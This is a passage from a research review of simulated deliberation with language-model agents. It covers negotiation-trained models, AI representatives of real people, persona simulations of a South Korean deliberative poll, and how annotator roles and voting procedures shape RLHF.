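| Single-agent baseline against original | 58.0% | 68.7% | 41.8% |
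| Negotiation-trained against original | 62.2% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent baseline | 51.4% | 40.4% | 72.8% |

When the question involved a conflict, the negotiation-trained model was clearly better than the baseline at resolving it and about as good on collective agency. It did worse on open-ended questions. Its scores on general tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics stayed close to the original model's.

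Discussion may not have caused the improvement. The negotiation-trained model was trained on dilemmas like those in the conflict test, whereas the baseline was trained on open-ended questions. The baseline also learned from its own scores instead of an outside judge's. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the dilemmas, the personas and the dialogue. A useful control would train a single agent on the same dilemmas with the same judge.

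Another weakness is that all the scores come from language models. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the discussions with the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 28% of the time, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.24. The researchers reply that training needs only the right order, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-5.2's average was 3.42 for discussions that GPT-4o-mini had scored 4 and 3.58 for those it had scored 5. With a difference this small, the two models would often disagree about which of two discussions was better, and training depends on those comparisons.

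In one published example, the trained model's answer appears to resolve a dilemma but doesn't. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. According to the answer, the therapist should guide the client towards a voluntary confession, which ensures the innocent person's release. But if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

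The zero score for disagreement is a serious drawback for pluralistic alignment. Someone who believes that the law should never permit assisted dying may have good reason to reject a plan that permits it, but this training would penalise a model for rejecting the plan on that person's behalf. The researchers warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The developers also chose collective agency as the value themselves, and no members of the public helped to define it or judge the results.

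### AI representatives of actual people

Other researchers have built agents that each represent a particular person, unlike the personas in Plurals and *Learning to Negotiate*. This raises the question of what an agent may do on that person's behalf.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report on a public website where people can send an AI agent to deliberate for them. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to take over one step of the process that the Habermas Machine uses. The two systems give people very different amounts of control:

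| | Habermolt | Digital representatives |
|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Answers to an interview, which the agent condenses into a memory | A written opinion on the question |
| What the agent may concede | It can write a compromise statement or rank one first, without asking | It can accept or criticise a draft statement in the person's place |
| How the person can correct it | By editing the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time | The experiment had no correction step |

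#### Habermolt

A Habermolt agent regularly checks for new deliberations and joins those for which its memory of the user seems sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, reads the other agents' opinions, and ranks the candidate statements that agents have proposed. The Schulze method then picks a winner. The agents don't argue with each other directly, so the process is more like a vote on compromises than a conversation. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until that agent reviews it.

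The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, the pattern suggests that the model's defaults fill gaps in an agent's memory of its user.

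Interviews can also distort people's views. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for under-15s. The parent may lean towards a ban if asked about children's mental health, and against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Users could correct such errors, but only eight of the 91 whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and Duys note that people have little reason to check on an agent if nothing depends on the outcome. Weekly emails point users to the action most likely to misrepresent them. But correcting the agent's memory affects only future contributions, so users have to find and fix earlier ones individually.

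Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods. They concluded that a statement cannot be both fully representative and fully specific, but their evidence is mixed. A single model told to be specific wrote the most actionable statements. Two language models judged whether these statements or an ordinary summary better represented each agent's user. In clear-cut cases, one model preferred the specific statements 26% of the time and the other 87%. The apparent trade-off therefore ranges from large to small depending on the judge, and the researchers did not ask the users themselves.

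#### Digital representatives

Jarrett and colleagues consider an agent a good representative of a person if it leads the group to a result that the members would value, on average, as much as the one they would have reached with the person present. The agent does not have to use the same words as the person.

The researchers tested this on records of real groups, using the opinions people had written but having a model write their critiques of the draft group statement. They trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on the critiques of 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. Critiques from models without this training led to revised statements with clearly lower predicted approval. Critiques from the trained models reduced predicted approval little or not at all, even when they replaced every member's critique. Another model predicted the approval, because nobody asked the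 participants to rate the new statements.

This experiment exposes a weakness in the definition. The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique often made little difference to the result. A representative can therefore pass the test because the mediator would have disregarded the person's critique anyway. In one case, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model agreed with the draft, while the larger one repeated the worry. A measure based only on outcomes might treat the two as equally good. Jarrett and colleagues say they intend their representatives for simulation, not to replace people who are accountable for decisions.

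### KITA AI: reporting a failure to agree

Habermolt always produces a winning statement. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers that can report instead that the agents did not agree. It has three main stages:

1. A language model proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect, each with a value system, or the user supplies the list. The researchers stress that later stages can't recover a voice that is missing here.
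2. The agents debate under formal rules. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats an objection as conceded if nobody answers it. The software records the arguments and objections as a graph and works out from it whether any proposal has survived.
3. The system writes reports that assess each proposal by different standards, such as a philosophical tradition or the United Nations' development goals.

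On assisted dying, such a report could show that agents representing patients and disability groups agree on the need for safeguards but not on whether any safeguard would be enough. This is more useful to a legislator than a vague statement both could accept. But the rule about unanswered objections could produce false concessions, since a model may overlook an objection that the person it represents would have answered.

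Disagreement between agents doesn't show that the public disagrees, because the designer may have chosen opposed personas. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output is not a consultation with the population and that experts need to interpret it. They describe a way to check the system against past policy debates but report no results from it.

### Three uses

Finding arguments is the least demanding use of a simulated deliberation. A developer can judge an argument about assisted dying on its merits, even if the persona that produced it is unrealistic. The main danger is that the simulation leaves out something important, which the developer can check by asking people with a stake in the question what is missing. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to this use than to simulating a public.

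Simulated discussions need more testing when they are used to produce training data, because nobody reads most of them and any bias in the scores becomes part of the trained model. A good test would be to ask people who disagree with one another whether the trained model handles their disagreement fairly.

Predicting a public's verdict is the most demanding use of simulated deliberation, because the agents have to start with the same spread of opinions as the public and then change their views as real participants would. Good arguments in the transcript aren't evidence that the agents do either, so researchers have to compare the simulation with real people who have deliberated.

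## Do simulated deliberations match real ones?

In a South Korean study, Jang and colleagues used six language models to test whether simulated deliberation can stand in for a real public. They first checked whether the agents' opinions matched the public's, then whether the agents responded to one another.

### Do the personas start where the public does?

The researchers took 640 personas from a collection grounded in Korean census data, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona had a written background as well as demographic details. It had to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, which came from national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people. These are four of the results for GPT-6-sol, the study's main model:

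| Position | Personas in favour | Survey respondents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | 90% | 68% |
| Use tougher penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Help families with tax breaks before cash | 11% | 56% |

Across the eight questions, the personas missed the survey result by an average of 31 percentage points. Guessing 50% every time would have missed by only about 9 points, because the public was fairly evenly divided on most of the questions.

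The personas were no better at showing which groups differ. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least likely to favour tougher penalties, but real respondents of that age favoured them slightly more than the youngest group did. The personas did no better where the real groups were more than five points apart, getting 14 of 39 comparisons right and 19 wrong.

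Personas in the same demographic group were also far too alike. Some of the original survey questions offered eight or nine options and asked for a first and second choice. On these questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas matched on the same traits.

The average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with demographic details alone and 31 with the full background, so adding detail beyond demographics did not help. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points, and none predicted the direction of group differences correctly more than 51 times out of 110. GPT-6-sol's average error was 33 points in a smaller test with American personas, so the problem is not specific to Korea.

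### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues next put the agents into rooms of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. Each agent also chose privately between the two positions before the discussion and after each round. By the end, between 35% and 50% of agents had changed sides. On six of the seven questions with enough personas on each side, the even split had become a clear majority.

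To test whether this was persuasion, the researchers ran the same agents in a sealed monologue, where each agent sees only its own earlier messages. The table shows the average number of the six GPT-6-sol agents that held each position after three rounds. The starting number was three in every room.

| Position | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | 5.70 | 5.70 |
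| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Help families with tax breaks before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Use tougher penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between the discussion and monologue conditions was within half an agent per room. The monologue is a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Agents in a discussion might still be responding to one another, but their changes of position are not evidence of this, because agents reach much the same positions alone.

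Random inconsistency doesn't explain the movement either. When agents answered the survey again without writing anything, 16% of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Writing arguments seems to draw a model towards one side. In a few rooms, all six GPT-6-luna agents initially preferred better school curricula to more support for childcare, but after three rounds all six preferred childcare.

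Other agents did have some influence. The outcome of a GPT-6-sol room differed between discussion and monologue by 0.32 agents more than between two runs of the monologue. Most of this excess came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were closely divided. Perhaps agents influence one another more when the underlying model has no strong leaning, but one question isn't enough to tell.

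An agent's own words had a much stronger effect. Depending on the model, 40% to 49% of agents changed sides when they had no reminder of their starting position. With a one-line reminder in the first round, only 0% to 15% did. When the researchers hid the agents' own messages from them during the private survey, 14% to 65% changed sides despite the reminder. A developer can therefore make agents much more or less likely to change sides by adding or deleting one line, and neither result is evidence of how many people would change their minds.

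### Replaying a real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. They also released the records of the first survey. Jang and colleagues used these records to build 498 agents per model, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's persona listed a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then discussed it in groups of six.

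The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
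| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel ended with a majority for resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority for halting it. Using the panel's first survey to predict the final result would have given an error of 2.2 points, compared with 10 points for the closest model. In every model, sealed monologues also ended with a majority for halting, within 9 points of the discussions.

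The panel's steady percentages exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at first, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% did so after the discussion. A simulation that forces every agent to take a side would miss undecided people forming a view, which may be the main effect of such a poll.

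The agents were better at ranking groups by support than they had been on the national surveys. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models correctly identified the more supportive one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The personas now included party affiliation, which may have helped. But the agents' level of support within a group still differed from the real level by 10 to 32 points on average.

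Giving agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final result closer to the real one, and five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming. This was mostly because agents took whichever side they were given, so such a simulation largely copies the first survey. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the agents given a side had chosen differently after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of these ended on the given side.

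#### Do agents listen to each other?

In a separate test, each agent received the same argument against its position, presented in four ways. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own previous message, 81% to 93% switched sides. With no label, 36% to 91% did. When it was attributed to "another participant", 10% to 57% did, and this was lower than with no label in every model. Deliberation depends on people taking strangers' arguments seriously. People might also discount such arguments, but the test had no human participants for comparison.

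#### Did the models know the result?

A model trained on text about the poll could repeat its outcome. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. That information should have pushed the agents towards resuming, but they ended up favouring a halt.

To test whether the plant's real name influenced the results, the researchers reran the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. The real name may therefore have made some simulations look better than they were. The control is imperfect because a model might still have recognised the case from the summaries, which mentioned a real earthquake and the project's actual costs.

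#### How close was the replica?

The real participants had three days, expert presentations, moderators and a chance to ask questions, while the agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns. Better information might have changed the agents' views, so the test doesn't rule out that some simulation could match the panel. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the right agents changed their minds. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have affected the results.

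A second poll gives a similar result. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses data from America in One Room, a US deliberative poll, to compare how 526 personas and real people revised their views on 72 questions after receiving balanced information. No model matched the human pattern. Gemini, Claude and Llama changed their answers five to seven times as much as people did. Researchers could also run simulated panels on the 65 proposals in *DeliberationBench* (2026), which combines results from four large US polls to judge how chatbots influence their users.

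### Polite discussions with little diversity

Agents could fail to predict a vote and still reason well together. Flechtner looked for good group reasoning in 1,980 runs, each with five agents. The runs covered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 set-ups of recent models and three conditions, with five repetitions of each combination. In the first condition, agents answered a survey twice without discussion. In the second, the prompt only asked them to deliberate. In the third, it also told them to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus.

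The agents' discussions scored almost as high as human ones on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in Europolis, a European deliberative poll. But such scores are weak evidence that participants are listening to each other, because in Jang and colleagues' experiment, sealed monologues scored at least as high as discussions on justification, respect and concern for the common good.

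Flechtner therefore also used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how closely participants' agreement on considerations matches their agreement on preferences. With the detailed prompt, discussion raised the agents' DRI by 0.029 more than answering the survey twice did. In the real assemblies, the DRI rose by 0.099. The agents' gain was largest, about 0.24, on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. This suggests that simulated discussion helps least on topics where values conflict most, although no single topic's result was statistically reliable.

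The comparison with people is also less certain than the two averages suggest, because the 95% intervals overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and 0.026 to 0.196 for people). The human figure is a simple before-and-after change, so it may include some effect of answering the same survey twice.

The clearest gap was in diversity. Flechtner measured how far apart each pair of group members was in their answers to the whole survey, including considerations and preferences. Before discussion, the average distance was 18.8 in the human groups and 6.5 in the agent groups. After discussion, it fell to 17.6 among people and rose slightly to 6.8 among agents. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared.

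Part of this gap comes from the design. The agents in most groups were copies of one model with the same instructions, no personas, and a setting that made the model's output as predictable as possible, so they were unlikely to disagree much. But groups that mixed different developers' models reached only about 9.5, so using several models is not enough to reproduce human variety. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) releases the test as an open benchmark called DelibSim. It reports the same figures from the same evidence, so it is not an independent replication.

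#### Adding personas

In a small pilot, Flechtner tested whether personas based on clusters of real assembly members would help. The average starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level. This is understandable because the personas emphasised each cluster's most unusual ratings of the considerations. On one topic, one of the five clusters contained only one person out of 29.

The extra diversity did not improve the DRI, which fell by 0.058, a change that could easily be due to chance. The agents' agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to the 0.077 rise among people on the same topics. Their agreement on preferences hardly changed (−0.008), whereas people's rose by 0.104.

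Flechtner concludes that people adjust their preferences to fit shared considerations, while agents adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. The data don't support the claim about agents. If they had done this, their DRI should have risen. A more cautious reading is that the agents came to agree more about the considerations without changing their preferences. Even that is tentative, because the pilot had only 60 deliberations on three topics, with two models.

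### How discussion changes what agents say

#### Facts disappear

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues. They broke each case into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change someone's judgement. Each agent started with some of the facts and a "yes" or "no" position. After every round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

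Over three rounds, the groups lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read which others. Interaction increased the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news issues, they lost 67.8% of the critical facts, compared with 19.2% when they went through three rounds without reading one another. In Jang and colleagues' study, hearing other agents made little difference to the final votes, but here it strongly affected what agents mentioned.

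The facts that remained tended to be more general. In a discussion of assisted dying, an agent might start by saying that two doctors must independently confirm a patient's diagnosis. By the third round, the group might mention only "appropriate safeguards", a phrase that both supporters and opponents could accept because it leaves out what they disagree about.

Some loss of detail is normal, since people also leave things out when they sum up a long meeting. Wan and colleagues tested whether the loss mattered, using dilemmas that had a widely accepted answer and that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a group discussion, the final judgement was wrong in about 19% of these cases. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but did little to preserve the facts.

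#### The model's own leaning

The agents' positions also converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would match half the time, so the model's own leaning has a noticeable but limited influence on the outcome.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, describe such a pull mathematically. In standard models of opinion change, people move towards a weighted average of their own and others' views, so nobody can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with. Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, b, a belief that attracts the agent whatever its neighbour says. If x is an agent's confidence in an answer and y is its neighbour's, then:

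new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. Suppose x is 0.60, y is 0.50, b is 0.95, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. The neighbour lowers the agent's confidence by 0.02 and the anchor raises it by 0.105, so the new confidence is 0.685, which is higher than either agent's starting confidence. A hidden anchor could explain how six agents who all start on one side can finish on the other.

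The evidence for the anchor model is narrow. The researchers tested three models on ten medical diagnoses, which, unlike value disputes, have correct answers. They estimated the anchors from some runs and used them to predict others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes, while the standard models explained about 5%. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better than the standard models on average, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. The researchers inferred the anchors from the agents' answers, and nobody has identified one inside a model.

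#### Who speaks first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had models decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, chosen because the forum's users disagreed about them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts at the same time, they agreed in 66% of cases. When Claude went first and GPT could see its verdict, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT went first, they agreed about 40% of the time.

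GPT-4.1 was therefore easy to influence before it gave a verdict but hard to persuade afterwards. In the simultaneous format, it changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are older models, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Still, a developer who runs a simulation with one speaking order can't tell how much of the agreement depends on that order.

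#### Disagreement in words only

Agents can also sound more or less agreeable without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, and in 10% to 19% when told to challenge each other. Each turn had its own instruction, so a single debate could include both kinds. Over whole debates, 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones, depending on the set-up.

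Strong opposition made little difference. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's central conclusion, the second model changed its answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Stating an answer had a much larger effect. The model Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose an average probability of 46% before it had said anything, and 93% once its answer was part of the conversation.

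### Do agents converge or drift apart?

These results seem to conflict. Agents changed sides in large numbers in one experiment and hardly at all in another, and their views converged in some studies but drifted slightly apart in Flechtner's. Most of the conflict disappears when one looks at where the agents started and what the researchers measured:

| | Starting point | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
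| Jang and colleagues | Three agents on each side | Private choice between two positions | Most rooms move to one side |
| Wan and colleagues | Assigned positions and different facts | Mix of "yes" and "no" positions | Less varied |
| Flechtner, main study | Nearly identical agents | Distance between answers to a whole survey | Slightly further apart |
| Flechtner, pilot | Five contrasting personas | Correlations between members' answers | More agreement on considerations only |
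| Qian | Each model's own answer | Chosen option at the start and end | Almost unchanged |

A vote can become unanimous while the underlying views spread out. Suppose five agents rate their support for assisted dying at 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, and anything above 5 counts as a "yes". If their ratings change to 6, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the vote goes from 3–2 in favour to 5–0, but the average distance between two agents' ratings rises from 1.2 to 2.2. Whether a study finds convergence can therefore depend on whether it counts votes or measures the distance between ratings.

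How much agents can converge also depends on how far apart they start. Flechtner's agents were nearly identical, so they had very little room to converge, and even small differences in how they responded to the discussion could push them further apart. When personas placed them far apart in the pilot, they did move closer on considerations.

Whether agents could see their earlier answers probably explains why they changed sides often in one study and rarely in another. Jang and colleagues kept each agent's initial choice out of the conversation, and nearly half of the agents changed sides. Qian left the initial answers in view, and almost none did. Flechtner's second survey also listed each agent's previous ratings before asking for new ones, which may have kept changes small. This explanation is not certain because the three studies used different questions and models, but Jang and colleagues'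 experiment with reminders supports it.

The human assemblies followed none of these patterns. People started far apart, moved slightly closer together and still held far more diverse views than the agents without personas ever had. A developer could adjust the prompts until a simulation reproduced that pattern for one assembly, but would need to test the same prompts on another assembly to know whether they had any predictive value.

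### Arguments for people to read

The strongest argument for simulated deliberation is that it can help people find reasons they had missed, which doesn't depend on any of these predictions. In 35 of the GPT-6-sol discussions, agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first message and 4.1 over the whole discussion. About three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. Someone preparing a public consultation on assisted dying could use such a discussion to find objections missing from the briefing materials.

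Reminding agents of their starting positions nearly stops them from changing sides, but it may help them give reasons for both. In a comparison of ten rooms of each type, 85% to 87% of agents with a reminder gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% without one. The agents that change sides most easily may therefore not be the most useful to a developer who wants arguments. Critical facts tend to disappear as agents talk, so it also makes sense to read the early messages as well as the final summary.

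Jang and colleagues say that they could not test this use directly because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their arguments. A language model counted the reasons, and a long list can still omit the one that matters most to a small group. This is a real risk when personas from the same group give such similar answers. It is also unclear whether the agents need to talk to each other. The sealed monologues scored highly, so a single model asked to list arguments for both sides could plausibly do as well for less money.

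Researchers could test a simulation by recording the arguments that people make in a real deliberation and counting how many of them the simulation also produces. They could compare that count with the number that appear in a single model's list of arguments. Participants could then mark any simulated argument that misrepresents their view.

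## When should a designer count judgements, hold a deliberation or do both?

The choice depends on what the developer wants from annotators. A developer who wants them to apply the company's policy can count their labels and correct mistakes. If annotators are instead deciding what the policy should be, the developer has no right answer to correct them against, and has more reason to let them hear one another's arguments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators and finds that developers often mix them.

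### Three roles for annotators

In the first role, extension, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, so the developer can overrule any label it disagrees with. OpenAI took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

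The second role is to provide evidence. Annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about the world (whether a dose is safe) or about a community (whether its members find a word offensive). The developer would be unreasonable to ignore good evidence, but can weigh it against other evidence.

In the third role, authority, the annotators' decision binds the developer because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to accept its decisions.

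Each role calls for a different way of working:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | People who judge as the developer would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which response best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
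| What to check | Agreement with the developer's own labels | Agreement among annotators | Whether the sample matches the population | Whether selection was fair and the developer kept its promise |
| How to combine | Majority label | Usually the majority label | Keep the percentages | A rule that the losing side can accept as fair |

These differences follow from what disagreement means in each role. Under extension, annotators are meant to apply the developer's view, so a dissenting label is probably a mistake. When annotators report on a community, their disagreement is part of what they are reporting, so removing outliers would make the report inaccurate. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement as a test of quality in the last two columns.

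Extension and authority can't be combined, because a panel chosen for agreeing with the developer has no independence. A court jury combines evidence and authority, since people accept its verdict partly because juries are often right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random. Coyne counts jury learning, in which a designer fills the seats with predicted annotators, as an example of authority. That claim seems weak by Coyne's own conditions, because the designer picks the jury that is supposed to bind the designer.

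Vague instructions can lead annotators to take on different roles without the designer intending it. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear whose standard to use. Two annotators could then disagree only because one applied company policy and the other followed their own conscience.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the question about assisted dying, lawyers could supply evidence about the current law, and a sample of the public could say which terms people find offensive. The developer could set the tone itself. Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, such as whether the chatbot should take a side. Counting is enough for the first three dimensions. Deliberation is more likely to be worthwhile for the last, because people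 have to share one rule and may not have heard the other side's reasons.

### Can a simulated participant fill these roles?

Coyne discusses models that apply written principles but not models that stand in for people. The answers below are therefore inferences from the three roles, not Coyne's own.

A model can extend a developer's judgement, because the developer can compare the model's labels with their own and correct them. The model's labels can also be evidence about facts if the developer tests their accuracy. But copies of one model don't make errors independently. If one copy misreads the law, the others probably will too, so a majority among a hundred copies adds little evidence.

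Evidence about a community's views has to match what its members think. The personas in the South Korean study would not meet this requirement, because their answers were far from the public's.

A simulated participant can't hold authority, however accurate it is, because it is not a member of the public and can't consent to a rule on behalf of someone who never appointed it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Even if simulating hard-to-reach people produced exactly what they would have said, consulting the people themselves could still make the decision more legitimate in their eyes.

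An agent that a real person has authorised, as on Habermolt, is a harder case. People delegate votes, but they need to know what their delegate is doing and be able to dismiss it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests another arrangement, in which AI debaters represent the stakeholders and a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain they reach. The committee keeps the authority as long as it has enough time and information to reject a bargain.

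### When votes on principles and votes on outputs conflict

Splitting a question into parts can produce a result that most annotators reject. Suppose a chatbot should add a warning to its reply only if the user is at risk and a warning would help. Three raters judge one conversation:

| | The user is at risk | A warning would help | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
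| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can always avoid such inconsistencies.

The same three people could therefore train a chatbot that warns, if the developer asks them about the premises and has a model apply the rule, or one that doesn't, if the developer shows them one reply with a warning and one without. Collective Constitutional AI is closer to the first method, since the public voted on general statements and a model applied them, while ordinary RLHF is closer to the second.

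When a warning requires both premises, voting on premises will sometimes produce a warning that voting on outputs would not, but never the reverse. Everyone who votes to warn also accepts both premises, so a majority for the warning is also a majority for each premise. The two methods can disagree even when each premise has wide support. If 70% of a large panel accept each premise, and their answers to the two are unrelated, only 49% accept both.

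If the raters' role is to give evidence, the better method depends on whether it is worse to omit a needed warning or to give one that would not help. Suppose each of the three raters is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. When a warning is needed, voting on premises produces one 61% of the time and voting on outputs 49%. When the user is at risk but a warning would not help, voting on premises wrongly produces one 17% of the time and voting on outputs 11%.

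If the raters hold authority, the developer has to decide whether that authority covers the reasons or the result. Voting on premises also gives raters a motive to misreport their judgements. Rater 2, for example, opposes the warning and could block it by denying that the user is at risk.

Discussion can remove the conflict when raters disagree about a fact. For example, Rater 3 may have missed a sentence in which the user mentions feeling hopeless. If another rater points it out and Rater 3 accepts that the user is at risk, the majority favours a warning by either method. Discussion can also create the conflict. If Rater 2 had started out accepting both premises, both methods would have produced a warning. If another rater had then convinced Rater 2 that warnings don't help, the two methods would have disagreed, as they do in the table.

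Some of the disagreement may remain however much people discuss it. People decide how likely harm must be before a user counts as "at risk" partly by weighing a missed danger against an intrusive warning. Discussion also can't settle which vote should count once people know the results, because each side will favour the vote that gives it what it wants. The developer should therefore announce beforehand which vote will count.

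### The case for negotiated standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers measure enjoyment but don't show whether the chatbot should generate those stories, and copyright holders may have a good objection. Adding up preferences also requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt people will ever agree on one.

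Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist alternative, in which stakeholders negotiate standards for a system's social role, such as general assistant or self-driving car. Stakeholders would only have to agree on some rules, not rank every possible outcome. The researchers expect this to be much easier, and they think self-interested developers could also benefit.

Levine and colleagues offer a formal version. For each possible agreement, they calculate how much each party gains compared with having no agreement, then multiply the gains. The best agreement is the one with the highest product. In the max-min example, the larger camp valued A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and the smaller camp valued them at 0, 3 and 1. If the chatbot refuses to answer until the camps agree, and the refusal is worth 0 to the larger camp and 1 to the smaller, B gives each camp a gain of 2, for a product of 4.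 The smaller camp would reject A, which leaves it worse off than a refusal.

If the chatbot takes the larger camp's side until the camps agree, however, that camp already has the outcome it likes best and so has no reason to negotiate. The result therefore depends on what the chatbot does without an agreement, and whoever controls that default has a large advantage.

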